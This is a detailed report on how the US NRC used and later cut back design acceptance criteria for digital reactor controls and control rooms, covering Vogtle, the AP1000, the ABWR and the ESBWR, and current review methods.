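Between 1997 and 2014, the NRC certified five reactor designs that relied on design acceptance criteria for the digital controls and control room. It licensed 14 reactors based on three of these designs, but utilities completed only two of the reactors, Vogtle Units 3 and 4 in Georgia, which use Westinghouse's AP1000 design.

| Design | Certified | Areas left to DAC | Licensed for a US site | Built in the US | Digital control and control room criteria closed |
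|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABWR | 1997 | Digital controls, control room, piping, radiation protection | South Texas 3 and 4 (2016) | No | Never completed |
| System 80+ | 1997 | Digital controls and control room, among others | No | No | Never completed |
| AP600 | 1999 | Digital controls and control room | No | No | Never completed |
| AP1000 | 2006, amended 2011 | Digital controls, control room, piping | Vogtle 3 and 4, Summer 2 and 3 (2012), and six more reactors by 2018 | Vogtle 3 and 4 | Partly by the 2011 amendment; the rest at Vogtle by July 2022 (Unit 3) and July 2023 (Unit 4) |
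| ESBWR | 2014 | Digital controls, control room, some piping | Fermi 3 (2015), North Anna 3 (2017) | No | Never completed |

No US utility applied for a license to build a System 80+ or an AP600, so the criteria for both designs went untested. Combustion Engineering had waited eight years for the System 80+ certification. The NRC staff approved the final design in July 1994, and the Commission issued the rule in May 1997, according to the NRC's *Standard Design Certification for the System 80+ Design* (1997). US utilities had stopped ordering reactors long before then. Korean companies later developed the System 80+ into the APR1400, which they built in South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The AP600 was too small to compete on cost, and Westinghouse enlarged it into the AP1000.

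In the System 80+ rule, the Commission explicitly settled whether the design needed additional or modified acceptance criteria, and barred people from raising the question in later NRC proceedings. Anyone who thought a software criterion was too weak had to object during certification, years before the owner produced a design that might expose the weakness.

### The ABWRs in Japan

In the early 1990s, while the NRC staff was working out the criteria, Tokyo Electric Power began building two ABWRs at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant with equipment from General Electric, Hitachi and Toshiba. Both had digital control and protection systems and screen-based control rooms. Unit 6 entered commercial operation in November 1996, six months before the NRC certified the same basic design, although the design of its digital controls and control room was unfinished in the certified version. Unit 7 followed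 in July 1997.

Engineers could therefore complete these systems with the technology of the time once a customer was paying for them, which is strong evidence against any claim that the design was impossible to finish. But in 1992 Taylor had argued only that the NRC would be unwise to freeze the details years before anyone was ready to build. The South Texas project supports his argument. By 2010, its plans included Toshiba chips with fixed logic and Westinghouse's Common Q computers. If General Electric had certified the Kashiwazaki equipment in detail, the project's developers would have had to buy equipment from the 1990s or seek approval to replace it.

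The Japanese plants were also licensed differently. Japan's regulators approved the detailed design in stages during construction, so Tokyo Electric did not have to settle every detail beforehand. Hitachi and Toshiba had developed much of the equipment, and General Electric may not have been free to submit all of the design information to the NRC.

The NRC could have used a finished design as an example without requiring anyone to copy it. The staff could have tested its draft criteria on the Kashiwazaki protection system, then on a version with a deliberate flaw, to see whether an inspector would accept the first and reject the second. It could also have taken response times and channel separation rules from a working design and made them criteria for later designs.

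### Westinghouse fills in the AP1000

The AP1000 is the only one of the five designs whose vendor later replaced much of its DAC with design information. The NRC staff approved the final design in September 2004, and the NRC certified it in January 2006 (NRC, 2006). The certification left piping, digital controls and human factors engineering to DAC.

Westinghouse had already started to supply the missing information. It had been preparing technical reports since late 2005 with NuStart, a consortium of eight companies that included several prospective buyers, according to the NRC's *AP1000 Design Certification Amendment* (2011). They began sending the reports to the NRC in March 2006, less than two months after the certification. In May 2007, Westinghouse applied to amend the certification. It argued that the additional information would make the plants more alike and licensing more efficient,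 because utilities planned to submit several applications in late 2007 and early 2008. Its September 2008 revision of the design document proposed changes to the DAC in all three areas. The amended certification took effect on December 30, 2011.

Digital technology was still changing in late 2005, but utilities were preparing to order plants and wanted a more complete design before applying for licenses. The designers finished the work when they had buyers, as also happened at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. Two cases cannot establish a rule, but they suggest that the lack of customers was at least as important as changing technology in keeping the earlier designs unfinished.

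Amending the certification also gave the public a chance to comment on the added design information. The NRC received more than 13,500 submissions, mostly variations of two letters. The great majority wanted the agency to wait for the lessons of the March 2011 accident at Fukushima. The NRC sorted the comments under headings such as the shield building, the containment and spent fuel. It had no heading for digital controls or the control room, although it may have put some comments on these under "other AP1000 topics".

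The NRC summarized the amendment as replacing the DAC with specific design information, but for the protection software this was only partly true in substance. The Vogtle license still contained criteria about the development process, which the owner treated as ordinary ITAAC in its notices. One was the criterion Jackson had used as an example of a DAC in 2008. Its list of development phases now began with an entry marked "Not used" and continued with system definition, development, testing and installation. Westinghouse had probably completed the missing phase before licensing, but the later phases were left to the license holder.

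### Software evidence at Vogtle

The NRC licensed Vogtle 3 and 4 on February 10, 2012, and two AP1000s at the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina seven weeks later (*Post-Combined License Part 52 Implementation Self-Assessment Working Group Report*, NRC 2013). Southern Nuclear, which runs Vogtle for Georgia Power and the other owners, was responsible for showing that the plant met its criteria.

In October 2019, more than seven years after licensing, Southern Nuclear notified the NRC that one of the software criteria was still open for Units 3 and 4. The company declared the criterion met for Unit 3 on December 19 in *ITAAC Closure Notification on Completion of ITAAC 2.5.02.12 [Index Number 551]* (2019) and sent a matching notice for Unit 4 the same day. The criterion required a report concluding that the development process sorted software by its importance to safety. The process also had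 to include requirements for managing the work, controlling versions and having independent reviewers check the results.

Southern Nuclear based its declaration on an inspection of Westinghouse's procedures. It cited Westinghouse's software manual, a description of the design process and a technical report with the inspection's results, all of which NRC inspectors could examine. The notice itself gives the public little more than a conclusion that restates the criterion.

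On January 31, 2020, Southern Nuclear sent a notice that Unit 4 had met the criterion from Jackson's talk, and on March 6 it replaced that notice with *ITAAC Closure Notification on Completion of ITAAC 2.5.02.11 [Index Number 550]* (2020). The criterion mentions a test of how quickly the protection system responds when its processors are under maximum load, but the report only had to conclude that the process provided for the test. Southern Nuclear gave no measured response time.

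Other criteria did require tests of the equipment. Southern Nuclear's *ITAAC Closure Notification on Completion of ITAAC 2.5.02.06a.ii [Index Number 530]* (2023) reported on July 14, 2023 that the company had completed a set of tests and inspections of Unit 4's protection system. The company submitted this notice more than three years after declaring the process criterion met and one week before it finished submitting notices for the whole unit.

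Both units received the same release of the protection software, 8.7.0.1. Unit 4 started with the final design and needed no field modifications, so its installation package left out the documentation for regression testing, which checks whether software changes have broken anything that used to work. Selin had predicted in 1992 that later plants would copy the first plant's system, and Unit 4 did, although it had the same owner and site as the first unit. Siess's warning also applies, because if the software contains an undiscovered error, both reactors have it.

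The closure notices also list a violation. As of May 25, 2012, 15 weeks after licensing, Southern Nuclear had failed to ensure that the regulatory requirements and design basis for the protection system were correctly translated into specifications, drawings, procedures and instructions. The NRC closed the violation in 2013, after corrective action. This is the most encouraging evidence from Vogtle about inspections, because errors in turning requirements into specifications were among the main dangers of relying on process criteria, and the NRC identified one years before fuel load. The notices do not describe the error in enough detail to judge how dangerous it was.

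Westinghouse's software manual, the basis for judging the development process, also changed during construction. In 2016, the NRC accepted requests from the owners of Vogtle and Summer to adopt newer versions of the manual and of the report on the Common Q computers, and audited the supporting documents. The license had referred to Revision 1A of the manual, according to the NRC, but the closure notices cited Revision 5, so the owner met the criterion under a later version than the one in force when it received the license. The staff had intended to allow such changes when it marked these documents as Tier 2*.

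### Four crews in a simulator

The AP1000 had a stronger criterion for its control room than for its software. Operators had to demonstrate that they could start the plant and bring it to full power, shut it down and cool it, and bring it to a safe condition after specified transients and accidents. This criterion measured what operators could do with the finished design, unlike the process criteria in the Fermi 3 license.

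Southern Nuclear's license application adopted the human factors overview from the amended certification without any departures, according to *Human Factors Engineering*, part of the NRC staff's review. The detailed plan for the simulator trials kept changing after licensing, and in August 2013 the company sent the NRC *Second Supplement to Request for License Amendment* (2013) about a revision of it. By then there was already a model notice for declaring the trials complete, *Revised Example D52* (2012), with blanks for the plant's name.

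Westinghouse ran the trials for Vogtle and Summer together, over four months, at its offices in Cranberry Township, Pennsylvania. Four crews from the two plants handled events ranging from an ordinary startup to accidents beyond those the plant was designed for. The simulator ran translated versions of the actual plant software. Seventeen NRC staff inspected the program between October 2014 and February 2016, compared with five at the South Texas trial inspection. The results are in the NRC's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Inspection of Westinghouse Electric Company Report Number 99900404/2015-201* (2016).

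The inspectors found no violations, but they noticed several problems that a review of the paperwork alone could have missed:

- Westinghouse had described some simulator faults as very infrequent, although its own records called them common or even frequent. It could therefore have wrongly postponed repairs until after the trials.
- In a pilot run, the observers stayed out of the controls area to avoid disturbing the crew and watched through binoculars. They seemed more interested in how well the operators performed than in how well the displays worked.
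- The simulator did not model how heat inside the containment would affect the water-level instruments, which could make their readings less realistic in an accident.

Westinghouse recorded all three problems for evaluation. The inspectors later confirmed that the company had corrected its account of the simulator faults, and they had no significant findings about the observers in the actual trials.

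The trials also exposed weaknesses in the control room. The discrepancies Westinghouse listed ranged from single serious problems, such as failing a pass/fail criterion, to groups of smaller ones that mattered in combination. The NRC inspectors considered the analysis thorough and noted that Westinghouse had postponed checking some features against the design guidelines because the design documents were not detailed enough. Parts of the control room were still unfinished more than two years after licensing.

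This is better evidence than Southern Nuclear's software notices offer, because people used the design under difficult conditions, failures were possible, and inspectors watched some of the trials. Power Magazine called human factors engineering "easily the brightest spot so far" in the development of Vogtle's instrumentation and controls. However, the inspection did not close the criterion. The NRC stated that listing a criterion in the report did not mean the owner had met it, and closure was up to Southern Nuclear. The company also had to meet related criteria, including one on whether the operators had the displays and controls they needed. It declared that criterion met for Unit 3 in December 2020 in *ITAAC Closure Notification on Completion of 3.2.00.04 [Index Number 751]* (2020) and later sent a corresponding notice for Unit 4.

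### Reaching fuel load

Vogtle's list of criteria became much shorter during construction. The NRC numbered the ITAAC sequentially when it issued the license, and the numbers ran to at least 751. By the end, Unit 3 had 398. The final Unit 3 list in the NRC's *Key for Inspections, Tests, Analyses, and Acceptance Criteria (ITAAC) Status Report* shows that license amendments had deleted many of the others or merged them with similar entries. The smaller count does not necessarily mean fewer checks, because one entry can absorb several others. The list also shows that the staff marked notices for two security criteria as potential problems, and Southern Nuclear had to supply new ones.

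Southern Nuclear also asked the NRC to reword at least one criterion. The change, requested in 2021, would let the company complete the criterion without altering the existing design. The company had sent a closure notice for that criterion a year earlier, and it made the request after discussing with NRC staff how to interpret the criterion. Nothing in the request indicates that the criterion was a DAC. Rewording can be the right way to correct a badly written requirement, but it also makes the criterion less independent of the design it is supposed to test.

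Disagreements about wording began soon after licensing. The NRC working group, which interviewed more than 70 current and former staff, examined a Tier 2* statement that allowed "the design shown, an equal design, or a better design" for key structures. The NRC staff thought this covered only minor differences in dimensions, while Southern Nuclear thought it covered more general design changes. During a dispute over steel reinforcement at Unit 3, the staff delayed enforcement while it discussed the matter with the company. Although this dispute was about concrete rather than software, the ACRS had warned of the same difficulty with ambiguous DAC.

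Georgia Power's *All ITAACs have been submitted for Vogtle Unit 3* (2022) announced that Southern Nuclear had submitted documentation for all 398 criteria at Vogtle Unit 3 by July 29, 2022. The NRC made its fuel-load finding on August 3, according to Southern Company's *Historic Nuclear Regulatory Commission 103(g) finding marks a critical step* (2022). For Unit 4, Georgia Power's *All ITAACs have been submitted for Vogtle Unit 4* (2023) reported the last of 364 submissions on July 21, 2023, and the NRC made its finding at the end of that month. Unit 3 entered commercial operation in July 2023 and Unit 4 in April 2024.

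The ITAAC stop being requirements once the NRC makes the fuel-load finding, as the NRC staff explained when it recommended the finding for Unit 4. The owner runs startup tests only after that finding. These take several months and provide important evidence of how the cooling and steam systems work together at full temperature and pressure with fuel in the reactor.

Vogtle was years late and billions of dollars over budget. Industrial Info, a trade publication, cited an estimate of $32 billion to $34 billion and said the owners had persevered through Westinghouse's bankruptcy and the COVID-19 pandemic. It did not attribute the delays to DAC. The owners of Summer stopped building their two AP1000s in 2017, after the bankruptcy and large cost increases. There is no good reason to blame DAC for either project's troubles or to credit DAC with limiting them.

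### South Texas and Fermi 3

NRG Energy, the main investor in the South Texas project, stopped funding its two ABWRs in April 2011, a few weeks after the Fukushima accident. The NRC issued the licenses in February 2016, but the owners gave them up in 2018 because they could not find enough investors. The project ended without completing its digital control and control room criteria.

Fermi 3 got its license in May 2015, but construction has never started, and its software and control room criteria remain open. Five license applications used its design, the ESBWR. When the NRC certified the design in October 2014, only the applications for Fermi 3 and North Anna 3 in Virginia were still active. Utilities had suspended two and withdrawn one, according to the NRC's *Economic Simplified Boiling-Water Reactor Design Certification* (2014).

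During the ESBWR review, GE Hitachi responded to comments from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards by explaining in more detail how the digital controls would keep redundant channels independent, behave predictably and have a diverse backup. It also added more DAC to confirm that the final design followed these principles, according to the committee's *Report on the Safety Aspects of the General Electric-Hitachi Nuclear Energy (GEH)* (2010). The committee supported the certification, but suggested that the staff consider requiring diagrams of the logic of the whole integrated system, which would have made the safety judgment more robust and later inspections easier.

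Westinghouse had buyers for the AP1000 and replaced many of its criteria with design information, while GE Hitachi left most of the detailed work on the ESBWR to a future owner and added criteria to control it. No utility built an ESBWR, so nobody knows whether its criteria would have worked.

### What two reactors can show

Vogtle is evidence that process criteria can be workable. Southern Nuclear met them, and the NRC accepted the results and allowed it to load fuel in both reactors. It is much less certain that the criteria would have stopped a dangerous design, because no owner has presented a completed digital protection system that failed them.

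The plant's operating record cannot settle this either. By December 2026, the two units had accumulated about six years of commercial operation between them. Even if neither had suffered a dangerous software failure in that time, a common statistical rule puts the upper limit on the true rate at 3 ÷ 6, or one failure every two reactor-years, at 95 percent confidence. That limit is far too high to be reassuring for a protection system. Because the units run the same software, they also provide less information than two separately designed systems would.

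Vogtle was also an incomplete test of the staff's 1992 proposal, because Westinghouse had completed much of the design before the NRC issued the license. No US owner has used DAC to take unfinished digital controls and an unfinished control room from certification to fuel load.

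## How did the NRC cut back the practice?

Between 2007 and 2018, the NRC looked for ways to reduce the use of DAC in future designs, raised its standard for accepting applications, and told applicants to justify any DAC they still wanted, but it did not prohibit them. A few years earlier, the staff had supported extending the practice to the AP1000's piping.

### An extension for the AP1000

Before Westinghouse applied to certify the AP1000, it agreed with the NRC staff to settle four questions that could affect the review. One was whether the design could rely on DAC. The ABWR and the System 80+ were precedents for leaving the digital controls and control room unfinished, and Westinghouse wanted to treat the piping the same way. That would mean supplying less piping detail than it had for the smaller AP600, whose certification included enough to satisfy the staff.

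The staff supported all three requests in a draft paper. For the digital controls and the control room, it relied on changing technology and missing equipment data, the conditions Taylor had set out in 1992. For the piping, it cited the AP1000's similarity to the AP600, a reason Taylor had not given.

The ACRS agreed in *Phase 2 Pre-Application Review for AP1000 Passive Plant Design* (2002), but thought the staff could have approved the piping criteria without the comparison. The committee wrote that as long as there was enough detail to resolve the safety questions, how much more to provide at certification was "a business decision". This is reasonable for piping, where engineers have an approved calculation method and a stress limit. The committee did not repeat its 1992 complaint about how much digital and control room work the criteria postponed.

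NRC regulations require a console that shows operators a minimum set of plant safety measurements. Westinghouse requested an exemption, and the staff and the committee agreed that the control room DAC would also cover this requirement.

The final paper, SECY-02-059, is dated April 1, 2002. The AP1000 design relied on DAC in all three areas when the NRC certified it in 2006.

### The Commission asks for fewer

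The commissioners changed course after a briefing on new reactors in October 2007. On November 13, they directed the staff to recommend ways to reduce the use of DAC in designs that the NRC had not yet certified, according to the ACRS. The instruction did not itself limit DAC or cover the four designs that the NRC had already certified.

The staff answered on May 6, 2008, in a memorandum titled "Evaluation of Potential Recommendations to Reduce the Future Use of Design Acceptance Criteria". In a passage that the ACRS quoted, the staff promised that "with or without the use of DAC" an application would contain enough design information for a final conclusion on all safety questions. Section 52.47 already required this, so the promise added no new limit, and its wording suggests that the staff expected some vendors to keep using DAC. The ACRS was not reassured, because deciding whether an owner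 had met the existing criteria would still require judgment.

The staff still had little experience closing DAC. A week after the memorandum, Ashcraft and Corp wrote that the coming work would be the first resolution of DAC, and asked what would happen if the NRC had "significant and/or numerous findings". They wanted companies to submit documents at regular intervals rather than all at once just before licensing or fuel load.

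The commissioners' 2007 direction required little, as the ESBWR shows. They meant it to cover designs the NRC had not yet certified, including the ESBWR. GE Hitachi added DAC during the review, and the NRC still certified the design.

By 2010, the staff was arguing more strongly for finishing digital designs early. At a meeting on the ABWR that May, it told an ACRS subcommittee that the NRC should approve digital controls during certification or the license review rather than through field inspections. The ACRS reported that the staff had tried to inspect safety and quality into systems in the field and that "it doesn't work well". A month later, NRC inspectors began the trial inspection for South Texas, because the staff still needed a way to inspect against the criteria it had already accepted, though it preferred not to depend on inspection. In August, the ACRS urged the staff to require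 clearer criteria in future certifications and to keep them as few as possible.

### Fuller applications

In April 2013, the NRC published its *New Reactor Licensing Process Lessons Learned Review*, a working group's study of the reviews that had led to the Vogtle and Summer licenses. The group found no significant problems with the Part 52 process, but the reviews had been longer and more technically difficult than the agency expected. The group traced many of the delays to the quality of the applications. In some cases, the NRC had accepted an application for review even though numerous deficiencies prevented it from setting a schedule.

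The staff planned to apply its acceptance standards more strictly and to audit draft applications for their level of detail, preferably early enough for applicants to fill the gaps. None of the group's seven lessons was specifically about DAC, so the study is only indirect evidence of a policy against them. The group suggested that, until the NRC wrote clearer guidance, applicants copy the level of detail in earlier certified designs. This advice could even have encouraged the use of DAC, because all of those designs had originally relied on them. A vendor that copied the amended AP1000 would have submitted much more detail than one that copied the ABWR.

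The NRC changed its acceptance standard in December 2014. The revised *Acceptance Review Process for Early Site Permit, Design Certification, and Combined License* (2014) requires an application to contain enough information for the staff to "conduct" their review. Before, it needed only enough for them to "begin". If a vendor submitted block diagrams of a protection system without describing how the channels communicate, the staff might previously have started with the diagrams and asked for the rest later. The new standard gives them a stronger basis for refusing such an application, unless the vendor can justify using DAC for the missing part.

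### A separate justification for each design

*Applications for Nuclear Power Plants* (2018), the first revision of Regulatory Guide 1.206, gives the NRC's clearest guidance on when a vendor may use DAC. The staff expects an "essentially complete" design but kept DAC as an option under either of two conditions. One is that "associated technologies could change so rapidly that the design could be rendered obsolete" before anyone builds it, which applicants had cited for digital controls and human factors engineering. The other is the "unavailability of sufficient as-built or as-procured information", which they had cited for piping and radiation shielding.

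The reasons for using DAC had changed somewhat since 1992:

| Area | Taylor's reasons in 1992 | The staff's reasons for the AP1000 in 2002 | The condition cited in the 2018 guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital controls | Changing technology and missing equipment data | One or both of Taylor's reasons | Changing technology |
| Control room | Changing technology and missing equipment data | One or both of Taylor's reasons | Changing technology |
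| Piping | Missing equipment data | Similarity to the AP600 | Missing equipment data |
| Radiation protection | Missing equipment data | Westinghouse did not request DAC | Missing equipment data, though recent designs had not used DAC |

The 2018 guide does not list similarity to an earlier design as a condition, so a vendor could not count on the staff's 2002 argument for piping. The clearest example of vendors giving up DAC while the NRC still allowed them is in radiation protection. Fredette had already left radiation protection off his list of DAC areas in 2009.

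The applicant has to discuss its plans with the staff early and include a justification in the application. In the justification, the applicant identifies the part of the design it wants to leave unfinished, the condition that applies, and how that condition relates to the part. The applicant also cites the design methods, the ITAAC, any supporting reports, and the information that an owner should not change without NRC approval, and discusses how the unfinished part could interact with other systems. The staff considers the particular design before deciding how much of the justification to accept.

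In 1992, by contrast, the staff named four areas and explained why the ABWR needed DAC in each. A vendor can no longer justify DAC with the general point that computers change quickly. For example, a reviewer could accept DAC for the choice of processors and still require the vendor to finish designing the communication between channels.

The staff also warned utilities that if they chose a design with DAC, they might have to give inspectors early access to work such as software development. When they completed the analysis, they might also find that they needed to change the plant's design or operating limits, sometimes with NRC approval. A utility can avoid some of this by including the finished design in its license application. The guide suggests doing so when another owner has already completed the same design while building its own plant.

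The same revision dropped the detailed description of the technical information that belongs in a safety analysis report, because it overlapped with the Standard Review Plan. The staff intended to update that material and publish it separately. For areas where applicants might use DAC, the revision referred them to several parts of the Standard Review Plan, including the chapters on digital controls and human factors engineering. Although the NRC made DAC harder to justify, the plan's 2007 section on ITAAC for digital controls still allowed them.

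### Which criteria still apply?

Legally, the cutback was modest. A company does not have to follow a regulatory guide, and the NRC can accept another approach if it supports the findings the agency must make. The binding requirement is still Section 52.47, which was already in force when Taylor proposed DAC.

Since 2007, Section 52.63 of Part 52 has allowed the NRC to amend a certification to add the detailed design information that DAC were meant to verify. Vendors can use this provision to replace the criteria with a finished design, but they are not required to.

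The new guidance also did not remove criteria from certifications the NRC had already issued. The certification rules for the System 80+, the AP600 and the AP1000 put the ITAAC, including any DAC, in Tier 1, so an owner still needs an exemption to depart from them unless the NRC first amends the rule.

How much this matters depends on the design:

- **ESBWR:** The DAC apply to any plant that uses the certification. At Fermi 3, they are also license conditions until the fuel-load finding.
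- **ABWR:** The NRC renewed the certification in 2021, so utilities can still choose the design.
- **AP1000:** The NRC replaced the DAC in the 2011 amendment, though some process criteria remained as ordinary ITAAC.
- **System 80+ and AP600:** The original 15-year terms of both certifications have ended, so their DAC have little practical importance now.

The NRC discouraged DAC in new designs but continued to enforce the ones it had already accepted. A utility that chooses an older certified design may still have to meet criteria that the staff would question in a new application.

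### Why did the NRC change course?

The timing of the 2007 direction probably had more to do with the approach of new orders than with any discovery about digital technology. In 1992, a vendor that finished its control system might have had to wait a decade or more for a customer. By 2007, utilities were preparing the first wave of license applications. In September 2009, the NRC had applications for 28 reactors at 18 sites, according to its 2013 review. With plants apparently a few years away, a finished design seemed less likely to become obsolete before construction. Open criteria were also a greater concern, because the staff might have to inspect unfinished designs at many plants at once.

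Vendors and utilities had their own reasons to finish designs earlier. In May 2007, Westinghouse asked to replace many of the AP1000's DAC, six months before the NRC's commissioners told the staff to look for ways to reduce the use of DAC. Respondents to a later NRC study praised Part 52 for reducing uncertainty by resolving safety issues before construction.

Experience with reviews is a well-documented reason for the later steps. The staff told the ACRS in 2010 that trying to add quality to finished systems through inspection had worked badly, and in 2013 the working group linked incomplete applications to long reviews. Neither statement shows that DAC in particular caused most of the delays, because an application can also lack information that the vendor should have supplied with or without DAC.

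As digital systems became more integrated, the NRC had a technical reason to ask for more design detail. But the staff conceded this in October 2010, almost three years after the commissioners gave their direction, so the concession is better evidence for why the staff continued the cutback than for why the Commission began it.

The committee's influence is harder to judge. It had warned about DAC since 1992, but in 2002 it supported extending them to piping and called the amount of extra detail a business decision. This was consistent with its view that safety questions must be resolved first, but the committee put little pressure on the staff to reduce DAC. Its most detailed criticism came in August 2010, after the Commission had asked for reductions, so it probably strengthened a change that was already under way.

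The evidence is weaker that the NRC cut back its use of DAC because digital technology had matured. The ACRS considered the logic of these systems well established, but in 2018 the staff still accepted rapid change as a possible reason for DAC, although it had become stricter about how vendors used that reason.

### Pressure for less detail

Finishing a control system before certification is expensive, and vendors still worry about being tied to old equipment. A speaker at a Commission briefing, quoted in an NRC transcript, complained that the review of a complete digital design resembled an independent design review and gave little credit to existing quality assurance programs. The speaker said the level of detail was unprecedented, placed "an undue burden" on two applicants and would discourage others.

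This objection has some force, because the NRC has to find reasonable assurance of safety, not redesign the system. Reviewers who ask about details that could not affect a safety function add cost without learning much. But asking for too little is also dangerous, as the ACRS's example of the failure analysis showed.

The NRC can also review design details without making all of them difficult to change. A vendor could show the staff a complete protection system, put its safety functions and independence rules in Tier 1, and describe the particular equipment in Tier 2. The staff could then examine a real design, and a later owner could still replace many parts without an exemption. The two tiers were available in 1992, so vendors did not have to leave the whole system unfinished to avoid committing to equipment that might become obsolete. However, finishing it would have meant paying for a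 design that a customer might later replace.

Political pressure for faster licensing has since increased. In May 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to rewrite its regulations and set a deadline of at most 18 months for deciding applications to build and operate new reactors. A short deadline gives applicants a reason to submit finished designs, since incomplete applications led to many earlier delays. But it also gives NRC staff and vendors a reason to postpone difficult questions until after the initial review, as DAC did in the 1990s.

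The 2026 changes do not settle which of these effects will be stronger. The rule on mandatory hearings does not concern how much of a design a vendor must finish. The larger package could affect DAC indirectly because it proposes to remove increased standardization as a reason for changing a certification. Westinghouse used that reason to argue for adding detail to the AP1000. If the NRC adopts the proposal but keeps the provision in Section 52.63 on supplying missing design information, a vendor could still replace DAC with a finished design. It would have to justify the change by the value of the information itself and could no longer add that later plants would be more alike.

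## How are unfinished digital controls approved now?

The NRC still approves digital controls before engineers have finished and tested the software. A vendor seeking certification may have no customer to pay for the programming, and the owner of an operating plant wants to know, before spending most of the money on a new system, whether the NRC will accept it. Benner and Arndt note in *How the NRC modernized its digital I&C infrastructure* (2021) that digital controls, unlike most other plant components, are reviewed while they are still being designed.

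The staff now has three methods besides DAC. It can review the system's basic arrangement against a few design principles. For upgrades at operating plants, it can approve the system design and leave the detailed software to a supervised development process. It can also approve most of a design and exclude a named problem from the approval.

### Judging a system before its code exists

The NRC's first guidance on digital systems, from the 1990s, relied heavily on the development process. Benner and Arndt explain that testing a sample of inputs reveals much less about a program than about an analog circuit, so the NRC based its confidence in software on the discipline of the people who developed it.

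The NRC staff still wants a disciplined process, but the agency's *Digital Instrumentation and Controls DI&C-ISG-06 Licensing Process* (2018) calls process "not a substitute for a review of the design". Reviewers must examine the system's architecture (the arrangement of its channels, computers and data links) and decide whether it follows four principles: redundancy, independence, deterministic behavior, and defense in depth and diversity. The NRC's web page on the current review framework, *Digital Instrumentation and Controls (I&C)*, lists simplicity as a supporting attribute, because reviewers can trace faults more easily through a system with fewer functions and connections.

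A reviewer can check redundancy from drawings. If any two channels of a four-channel system can shut down the reactor, the system can still do so when technicians have one channel out of service and another fails. But if two channels share a power supply, losing it while a third channel is out of service would leave only one.

Independence depends on the links between channels, and between the protection system and less important equipment. Operators' displays, for example, need data from the protection system. If the link's hardware can only send data toward the displays, a fault in the display computer cannot travel back, whatever software either computer runs. If the link works in both directions and software blocks the unwanted messages, the reviewer has to judge that software too.

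Deterministic behavior means that the same inputs always produce the same response within a predictable time. Suppose a processor reads its inputs every 50 milliseconds and always finishes its calculation before the next reading. A change just after one reading waits almost 50 milliseconds for the next, and the result is ready at most 50 milliseconds later. Each processor adds no more than 100 milliseconds, so three in a row add no more than 300. If the accident analysis allows 500 milliseconds, 200 remain for the sensor and the switches that release the control rods. A reviewer can do this calculation without any code, but someone must later confirm that the finished programs meet their time limits.

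Diversity is the easiest of the four to judge early, because the analysis assumes that the main software has already failed. Under a policy the Commission adopted in July 1993, applicants must treat a common-cause failure of digital equipment as unlikely but possible, and show that the plant could cope with it. For each accident in the plant's safety analysis, engineers assume that the protection system does not respond and work out what else would protect the reactor. They may use realistic assumptions instead of the pessimistic ones that ordinary accident analysis requires.

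The NRC's *Licensing and Inspection Lessons Learned from Recent DI&C Modernization* (2022) gives an example. In the original analysis, the reactor shuts down automatically after about five seconds. If the owner instead relies on an operator to shut the reactor down after ten minutes, the owner may need a new analysis to show that the plant stays within its limits. Accidents that don't involve the protection system need no new analysis.

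These principles would not catch every dangerous design. The system in the Fermi 3 example, which discarded off-scale water levels, could have four separate channels that all work promptly and predictably but discard the correct reading. The diversity analysis would cover this error only if the backup treated off-scale readings differently.

The backup requirement has also become more flexible. In May 2023, the Commission expanded its 1993 policy to let applicants use risk estimates to justify how much diversity an important system needs, according to the NRC's *Annual Update on Activities* (2023). This could spare owners from installing backups that add little safety, but it gives more weight to risk estimates, which are especially weak for software. In 2021, Benner and Arndt wrote that accurately modeling software reliability was still quite challenging.

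The annual update also describes research that could help reviewers find mistakes in requirements. NRC staff built a model of an example protection system and used it to check the design analytically. They concluded that this approach could meet existing regulations with less uncertainty than current methods. The approach is close to the 1997 recommendation of the National Research Council's committee that requirements be precise enough to analyze. The final report on the modeling came out in October 2022, and the staff thought more research would be useful.

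### From mPower to NuScale

The staff first organized a whole review standard around the design principles for mPower, a small reactor that Babcock & Wilcox was developing. Ian Jung, the head of an NRC instrumentation branch, explained the reasons to an ACRS subcommittee in May 2014 (NRC, *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems*, 2014). Under the existing review plan, the staff went through a plant's control systems one at a time, but most new reactors spread the functions across highly integrated equipment. New staff also had to work out for themselves which parts of the old guidance applied.

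The mPower standard began with the principles and had appendices on architecture, hazard analysis and simplicity. In a hazard analysis, engineers look for ways a system could cause harm, including when every part works as designed, as with the off-scale water-level rule. The staff spent a morning on hazard analysis at a public workshop in November 2013 and told vendors that traditional techniques could miss some of these problems. Jung credited the ACRS with prompting the staff to make the changes.

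Two committee members, John Stetkar and Dennis Bley, nevertheless objected to how the standard used risk. The standard sorted equipment by whether it was formally safety-related and whether it was important to risk, but prescribed the same depth of review for all safety-related equipment. Stetkar asked why a reviewer should spend as much time on a safety-related item that hardly affected risk as on one that affected it more. Jung replied that risk assessments of digital systems had proved very difficult, so the staff could not easily use them to decide which components mattered less. Stetkar had a good argument for saving effort, but Jung's caution was reasonable if nobody could reliably make that distinction.

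Babcock & Wilcox slowed the project before submitting an application. The staff then used the same approach for NuScale's small reactor. Benner and Arndt describe this as the first use of such a standard to evaluate a highly integrated digital design. The NRC certified that reactor in 2023. The APR1400, the Korean successor to the System 80+, was already operating in South Korea when the NRC certified it in 2019.

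A certification may still contain DAC after its architecture passes review. Reviewers can approve the arrangement of channels while leaving software development subject to ITAAC, and whether those ITAAC are labeled DAC may matter less than what they require. At Vogtle, for example, the owner still had to meet process criteria for software after the NRC had replaced the AP1000's DAC. To tell whether a newer certification defers design decisions in the same way, one has to read its acceptance criteria and see what they leave undecided, whatever they are called.

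### Approving an upgrade before the factory test

The owner of an operating reactor usually needs a license amendment to replace the reactor's protection system. In the traditional process, the NRC decides on the amendment after the vendor has built the new system and tested it at the factory. After the industry asked for faster decisions, the 2018 guidance, ISG-06, added an alternate process in which the NRC can decide once the system design is complete, before the vendor builds and tests the equipment.

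| | Traditional process | Alternate process |
|---|---|---|
| When the NRC decides | After it evaluates the factory test | After it evaluates the system design |
| Computer platform | May be new to the NRC | The NRC must already have approved it |
| Evidence about the software | Its plans, proof that people followed them, and acceptable design outputs | The system design, the development plans, and the owner's oversight and commitments |
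| Work after approval | Installation and site tests | Detailed design, coding, factory tests, installation and site tests |

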